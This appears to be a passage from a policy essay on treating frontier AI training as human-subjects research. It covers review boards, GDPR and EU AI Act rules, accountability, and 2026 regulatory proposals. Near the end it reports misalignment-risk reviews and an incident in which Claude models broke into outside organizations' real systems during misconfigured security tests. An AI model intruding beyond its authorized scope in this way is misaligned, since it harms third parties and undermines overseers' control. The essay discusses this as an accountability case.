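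A company would probably prefer approval of its whole programme. If its application said only "we train and improve language models", the board could not judge the risks and would in effect be approving whatever the company chose to do. Boards normally review riskier studies at least once a year, which might limit the problem, but by default the yearly review ends once only data analysis remains, and a company could argue that pretraining is only data analysis.

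A mixed approach seems most workable. The board could give standing approval to datasets and rater arrangements, and separately review any live test that might hurt someone. Tests of button colors could go ahead under a general rule.

### How well review boards work

Nobody has measured whether review boards protect people. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that neither OHRP nor the FDA had assessed this, although other official bodies had recommended it since 1998. This is partly because protection is hard to measure. If no one gets hurt in a study, the board may have prevented an injury, the researchers may have been careful, or the study may have been harmless from the start.

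OHRP and the FDA mostly check whether boards follow procedure. OHRP had three or four staff working on compliance and made about seven inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, while more than 1,600 organizations ran boards that reviewed research supported by the health department. At that rate, inspecting them all would take more than two centuries. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year. The most common complaints in its restriction and warning letters to boards were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures.

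GAO had tested boards more directly in 2009, when its investigators invented a medical device and sent a proposal for testing it to three independent boards. One board approved it and later closed. Three boards are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the test is a good model for a larger study. Invented proposals with known ethical flaws would show how often boards notice the flaws, and an AI version could include a proposal for a live test with no stopping rule.

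There has been little progress since the report. By December 2025, according to GAO, the health department had consulted experts on how to measure effectiveness but had adopted no new method. OHRP blamed staff cuts for slow work on its data and inspections. The FDA calculated that inspecting every board once every five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times as many as it does now.

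Having boards review training runs would extend a system whose effectiveness is unknown. That is a reason to start with the parts where a board has something specific to check, such as raters' contracts and the stopping rules of live tests.

A board may end up serving the organization that pays for it. Independent boards, which belong to no research institution and charge for reviews, handled 25% of investigational drug research in 2012 and 48% in 2021. Private equity firms own the two big groups formed by mergers of these boards. Several experts told GAO that independent boards might approve studies quickly to please clients. University boards have conflicts of interest too. In a 2015 survey of board members at academic institutions, a quarter of those with a conflict said they had voted on the study concerned.

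Review boards have ways to manage conflicts of interest, but these work better for one member's shares than for the organization's own income, on which the Common Rule has no requirement. In *Does Current IRB System Ensure Ethical Research*, an article for people who run review boards, DeCausey says that members should declare their interests, withdraw from decisions that involve them, and get training to spot the less obvious cases. Five of the six independent boards that GAO studied also barred their own business staff from membership. A commercial board with hundreds of clients can afford to lose one, but a board inside an AI company has only that company as a client, and the company also employs most of the board's members.

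Board review can take weeks or months. At UT Southwestern, a medical center in Dallas, the monthly median time from submission to approval for studies that needed the full board ranged from 38 to 85 days between December 2023 and December 2024, according to its published figures. Expedited review isn't always faster. At Mount Sinai, the median time for a first review in 2024 was 62 days by the expedited route and 59 by the full board. A software team that runs a new test every morning could not wait that long for approval of each one.

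But these are academic boards with long queues of medical trials, and most of the experts GAO interviewed considered independent boards efficient. Developers also plan a large run months ahead, so a board could review the file while engineers were still testing methods on small models. Like cost, delay is therefore mainly a reason not to review every small test.

**Lack of expertise.** *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (2026), from TechInHSR, a newsletter for research compliance staff, describes a significant gap in AI knowledge on review boards. A board that can't tell whether a filter for names works will have to take the company's word for it. The regulation lets boards invite specialists, who may advise but not vote. For frontier training, it is difficult to find specialists who don't work for a developer or hope to. Still, board members could ask much of what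 they'd need to about raters and users without understanding neural networks, including what happens to a rater who has nightmares.

### Review inside companies

Facebook set up a panel of employees in 2014 to review its own work, and Microsoft Research has an ethics review program with a board registered with the federal government. Mary Gray, an anthropologist who has chaired it, describes it as the only one of its kind in the technology industry. Registration is weak evidence of quality, since GAO registered a fictitious board in 2009 and health officials replied that they didn't check whether registrations were true. But Microsoft chose to set up the kind of board that the Common Rule requires of universities, which shows that a software company can do it.

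A board for researchers may not see what product teams do. Microsoft has a separate process for sensitive uses of AI, meaning systems that could affect someone's legal position or opportunities in life, injure them, or threaten human rights. In a 2024 report, the company counted more than 900 submissions since 2019, almost 300 of them in 2023, but that count doesn't measure how often the process changes a decision. Unlike a review board, the process can consider harm to people who aren't research subjects. However, it starts from a proposed use, and a general-purpose model has no single use to assess when training begins.

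Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board of outside experts that could only advise the company. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a limited trial of Taser-armed drones with police. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project. The members influenced the company only by resigning publicly, which they could not do a second time.

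### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University built a review process for the harms the long-range effects clause excludes. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist there, and five colleagues described it in a 2021 paper, *Ethics and Society Review*. Researchers who apply to the university's AI institute for a grant write a short statement on how their project could harm society, or groups within it, and what they will do about it. Faculty from several disciplines read the statement and may ask for changes. The researchers can't receive the money until they complete the process.

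Bernstein and colleagues evaluated the first year with surveys and interviews. All 26 researchers who answered the survey were willing to go through the process again, and 58% thought it had influenced the design of their project. The panel's most common concerns included harm to minority groups, possible misuse of the results, and datasets that left some people out.

These results are encouraging about the burden on researchers but much less informative about protection. The researchers were judging a process run by colleagues who controlled their grants, and changing a design doesn't necessarily make it safer. The evaluation also had no comparison group. Even so, if more than half of a group of academics say that writing a short statement changed their plans, the exercise is probably worth the few hours it takes.

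The Stanford process depends on the funder's control of the money, and a company that pays for its own training has no outside funder. But somebody inside the company decides which team gets the computing power for a large run, and that person could withhold it until a panel had read a statement of risks. This would copy the Stanford design fairly closely. The panel would need some members from outside the company, or it would have the same weakness as Facebook's.

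### Review in stages

Eto, Miller and colleagues propose matching the review to a project's maturity. TechInHSR sets out three stages. In development, a system learns patterns from human data. In validation, researchers compare its output with real outcomes, but nobody acts on the output. In deployment, the system affects people. Each stage has its own risks, consent requirements and review questions.

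This plan would suit a seizure-prediction tool very well. The board would first ask about the privacy of the records, then about accuracy, and only later about what happens when a neurologist relies on a wrong prediction. The developer wouldn't have to answer questions about hospital use before anyone knew whether the tool worked.

Frontier models fit the stages less neatly. Pretraining, rating and training on conversations belong to development, and live tests belong to deployment. But chats with a deployed model, and clicks like those behind OpenAI's sycophantic update, become training data for the next model. A company is therefore usually in both stages at once. A general chatbot also has no obvious equivalent of validation, because it has no single outcome to predict. The company could still hold back a model while outsiders tested it for sycophancy and other known faults.

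Reviewing a training run in stages would help a board ask its questions at the right time, but it would not let an American board consider more kinds of harm, because the clause on long-range effects applies at every stage.

### China's rules

China requires ethics review inside companies that develop AI. Its general rules of 2023, translated by Georgetown University's research center CSET as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, already required organizations doing ethically sensitive research to have an ethics committee. Ten government departments adopted more detailed rules for AI on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026). They published the rules on 3 April (Xinhua, *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance*, 2026), and the rules took effect immediately.

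China's measures apply to "scientific research, technological development, and other activities" that may raise ethical risks, according to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026). A Chinese developer therefore can't avoid review by calling a training run product development, whereas the American definition of research would allow this.

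The person in charge of a project applies to the company's own committee or, if it has none, to an outside service center. The application describes the algorithms, data sources, expected uses and users, ethical risks and emergency plan. At least five members meet to review it, with expertise in different fields, such as technology, ethics and law. They normally have 30 days to approve the project, require changes or reject it, and they review it again at least once a year. A simpler procedure covers projects no riskier than daily life.

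The committee considers whether the project serves human well-being, whether the choice of training data is fair, whether users can control the system, and whether the company discloses its risks. It therefore considers effects on society that an American board must ignore.

For a few kinds of project, experts organized by the government check the committee's decision. These projects include models able to influence public opinion or mobilize people, which seems to describe any popular chatbot. But this check may not be needed if the system already goes through another official procedure that includes ethical requirements, such as registration of a generative AI service. Many public chatbots in China have to register, so the company's own committee may often be the only ethics committee that examines the training.

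Capture is therefore as much a risk as it is in an American company. The measures require companies to let their committees work independently, register them on a national platform and submit annual reports, but the company still pays for the committee. The state has interests too. CSET's summary of an earlier draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, describes committees checking that technology doesn't endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. A committee allowed to weigh a model's effects on society could also weigh whether the model helps people criticize the government. The American clause protects researchers from that kind of judgment, but it also leaves real dangers out of the review.

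It is too early to know how the committees behave. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May that the government was starting a pilot in selected regions to explore practical ways to do the reviews. The criteria also do little for someone in Ines's position. A developer in Hangzhou that wanted to train on a patient's chats would have to explain its data sources and privacy measures to the committee. China's personal information law may require the patient's consent, but the committee's questions don't mention consent.

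## Accountability under a research classification and under present rules

Research rules also determine who has to answer when a study goes wrong. The clearest American example is a 2001 asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, for which Ellen Roche, a healthy laboratory technician, volunteered. The lead researcher, Alkis Togias, had volunteers inhale hexamethonium, a drug the FDA had not approved for use in humans. The first volunteer coughed and was short of breath for eight days. Togias's team gave the drug to more people before those symptoms had cleared up and without reporting them. Roche was the third to inhale it, and she died.

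### The Johns Hopkins suspension

That July the Office for Human Research Protections (2001) sent inspectors to Baltimore and wrote to the university's officials. In its letter, the office identified Togias as the principal investigator, the person responsible for a study. His team had missed published evidence, easy to find in a routine search, that the drug could damage the lungs. It had changed the drug solution without the review board's approval, and the consent form described hexamethonium as a "medication". The board had approved that form and had not asked for enough information about the drug.

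The inspectors then looked beyond Togias's study and found that the university's boards discussed hardly any new projects at meetings, and that the medical school's boards had no minutes yet for 18 of their last 21 meetings. The office had already raised some of its concerns in an October 2000 letter, eight months before Roche died.

The Office for Human Research Protections suspended Johns Hopkins's assurance, its written promise to the government to follow the Common Rule. The Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001) explains that a suspension in effect stops all research that needs a review board. According to California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research*, the order affected 2,400 studies with at least 15,000 patients and volunteers. Researchers could continue treating people already enrolled only where that was in their interest. The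 university sent a plan of corrections two days later, the office reviewed it, and most studies resumed within three days of the order.

Stopping 2,400 studies over one death gave every researcher and dean at the university a reason to care whether the boards did their job, even if it looks harsh. An AI company faces no comparable threat. If one live test encouraged a user like Ines to stop taking her epilepsy medication, and she had a seizure, no authority would suspend the company's other tests. OpenAI itself decided to withdraw its sycophantic update in 2025, and it chose what to publish about the episode.

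The office's power has limits, though. It can't fine anyone, and it has no hold on an organization that never gave an assurance.

The Common Rule doesn't give subjects a right to sue over violations either. American courts have generally dismissed claims based directly on it, so injured volunteers have to rely on state law, such as negligence. That can be enough, as when Johns Hopkins reached a private settlement with Roche's family. A month after the suspension, Maryland's highest court ruled on a study by the Kennedy Krieger Institute, which the suspended assurance also covered. Researchers there had compared cheaper ways of reducing lead paint in homes where small children lived. The court held that researchers can owe their subjects a special duty of care and that a signed consent form can be a contract. So, at least in Maryland, the research label may help an injured person in court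 even when the federal rule gives them no claim.

### Fines and claims under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, Ines can complain to the Portuguese data protection authority without waiting for an inspector. The authority would probably pass a case about Anthropic to its Irish counterpart, because the controller is the company's Irish subsidiary. The controller must keep records of how it uses personal data, assess the risks beforehand if the use is likely to put people at high risk, and report most data breaches within 72 hours. It must also be able to show that it follows the rules, so an authority can find a violation even if nobody has been harmed.

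For the most serious violations, an authority can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Four percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 alone would be about $650 million. An authority can also order a company to stop using data. Italy's authority gave OpenAI such an order in March 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month until it had made changes. That is the closest thing to the Johns Hopkins suspension that an AI company has faced in Europe, and the authority did not need to decide whether ChatGPT was research.

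Ines can also sue for compensation. In a 2024 case about data that strangers had scraped from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of one's data is itself a form of damage, and suggested that about €100 might be appropriate. Few people would go to court alone for that amount, but a consumer group could combine thousands of claims.

Classifying training as research would leave the fines and the right to sue in place, but fewer of the company's actions would be violations. If training were scientific research, the company might lawfully refuse to erase Ines's posts, and she would have no violation to complain about. The GDPR also barely covers injuries that don't involve misuse of data, such as when a chatbot makes a lonely user lonelier but may have handled their messages properly.

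### The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act regulates the models themselves. The CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) summarizes the main thresholds. A model generally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce text, audio, images or video. The Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk, meaning risk to society at large, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Commission kept to this date although several companies and other groups had asked for a delay.

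Every developer of such a model must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

The developer of a model with systemic risk must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

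The public summary gives people in Ines's position information they didn't have before. In the Commission's template, a large developer lists the most heavily scraped 10% of the web domains it used and states whether it trained on users' conversations. That list will include a big social network but probably not a small epilepsy forum. Even if Ines finds the forum there, the Act gives her no right to have her posts removed, so she would have to go back to the GDPR. The summary also informs the public only after the fact, so it doesn't replace asking each person for consent beforehand.

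### How the research label removes oversight

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems and models that a developer has made and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. Under these rules, a company whose training counted as research would face less oversight and answer to fewer people.

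A model that a company sells plainly fails the "sole purpose" test, but it is harder to say whether Article 2(8) covers the training run that produced it. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats a model's life as beginning with the large pretraining run. It expects a company to estimate the computing power before the run and to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, which can be before training ends. On this reading, a company that intends to sell a model can't treat the training run as private research, although most of the paperwork is due only at release.

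Live tests on the public have less protection from the Act, because the exclusion in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. For some high-risk systems, the Act borrows from research ethics. A company testing hiring software on real applicants before release must normally get their informed consent and a national authority's approval. A general chatbot isn't on the list of high-risk systems, so a company can test a new tone of voice on Ines without her informed consent or an authority's approval.

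The larger gap concerns models that a company never releases. A developer could train its most capable model, use it only inside the company to design experiments and write the code for later models, and argue that the Act doesn't apply because the model exists solely for scientific research. One good reply is that speeding up work on the next product is hardly the sole pursuit of science. Another is that a recital to the Act suggests that a model counts as being on the market if the company's internal use of it is essential to a service it sells. But the Act doesn't define scientific research, and an outsider may not know that the model exists. This loophole is much more serious than any dispute over erasure requests, because everyone would be at risk, not only the people whose data the company used.

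### American law and voluntary commitments

California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest of them must publish a safety framework, a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of how they assess the risks of using models internally. The law has no exemption for models built for research. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. However, the definition of an incident is narrow. It includes deaths or injuries after a company loses control of a model, for example, but would not include nightmares a rater has because of the work. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* cites the laws of California and New York as already requiring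 safety frameworks and system cards, which describe a model's abilities and dangers.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported at the end of November that federal legislation had largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. President Trump signed an executive order in June that lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, but developers can decline to take part, according to Newsday (2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reports that the administration declined to publish the resulting framework. Also in June, the government used export controls, which are part of foreign trade law, to in effect suspend Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public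 access.

In September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala (2026), *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). A company that broke it would lose some reputation, whereas a company that broke its assurance to the health department could lose its research funding.

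*Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight*, from the research institute Data & Society, criticizes the focus on testing before release. The institute also wants monitoring after release, and a role for independent researchers and the communities that AI systems affect. Raters and users would be obvious candidates for such a role, since they notice some harms long before laboratory tests detect them.

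### Risk reports and outside reviewers

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, is the closest thing in the industry to the file a researcher submits to a review board. It covers three dangers: models that act against their developers' wishes, AI that speeds up its own development, and AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons. None of these dangers concerns the people whose words or work went into the models.

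METR, a non-profit that evaluates dangerous abilities in AI, reviewed the report in two parts. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had seen only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions.

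METR got much more information for the second part. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The accompanying study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. That may be a good reason, and METR was at least able to tell readers about the redactions, but readers have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they can't see.

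A review board also works mostly in private, but it can refuse to approve a project, an important power that METR lacks. Anthropic can train its next model even if METR publishes concerns.

Anthropic has also published something close to an adverse event report. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' real computer systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test records. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering records to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million records, found no further cases as serious, and notified the organizations affected. Preparing records for an outside reader helped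 to uncover the fourth case, which is a good argument for making such access compulsory.

### The 2026 proposals

Several proposals from 2026 would turn some of these voluntary practices into law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June, which appeared alongside the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. In November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published five principles for legislation, the most detailed plan from a developer's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he opposes a pause but wants companies to slow down enough to work safely.

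Under the plan, a company would assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organizations would test the models. Evaluators would work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block releases, internal use and training runs that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. The company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later models.

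This plan already contains much of what makes research accountable, including an assessment at the start, outside scrutiny, incident reports and a power to stop the work. It would go beyond the Common Rule by applying regardless of who paid for the training and by counting harm to the public. It would also close the gap in Europe's exclusions, because it covers models that never leave the company.

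But the plan doesn't cover the people involved in training. Nobody would ask Ines for consent or tell her about a live test, and she couldn't withdraw. Companies would disclose incidents "attributed to that model", so an injury to a rater while the model was still in training might not qualify. The principles also don't require a named person to answer for a run. Adding that requirement would take little effort, and it would give an inspector one person to question instead of 300 engineers who had each made a small part of the decision.

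Critics mostly object to the plan on other grounds. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, but would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research than block models at certain levels of ability. He and his colleagues estimate that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. They accept that decisions to block a model will be contested, but still prefer them to trusting companies to weigh public risks against their own benefits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responds to Amodei's earlier essay by asking whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow. This is a fair objection to the voluntary commitments, but a weaker one to licensed testers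 and a government veto.

Amodei also wants to keep ordinary liability, so that a careless company could still be sued even if it followed the new rules. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), and adds that liability is not enough on its own. For someone hurt by a chatbot's advice, liability may matter more than the rest of the plan, since it is the only part that could get them compensation.

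The table compares accountability under present rules with accountability if training counted as research. The right-hand column assumes that the Common Rule would apply to the company.

| Harm | Who answers to whom now | What the research label would change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model repeats Ines's account of a seizure | The company, to data protection authorities and to Ines in court | The company could refuse more of her requests |
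| A company trains on American users' chats after promising not to | The company, to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general | It would also answer to a review board, which could waive consent |
| Disturbing material makes a rater ill | The employer, to the rater and labor authorities | A named investigator would also have to report the injury to the board |
| A live test harms a distressed user | The company, to the user in court | The board could stop the test, and the federal office could suspend the company's other federally supported studies |
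| A released model helps a criminal attack a hospital | The company, to the European Commission, to California if the incident is grave enough, and to victims if it was careless | Almost nothing, because the board may not weigh this harm |
| A company loses control of a model it uses only internally | The company, to California and possibly to the European Commission | The Commission would lose its authority if the model existed solely for research |
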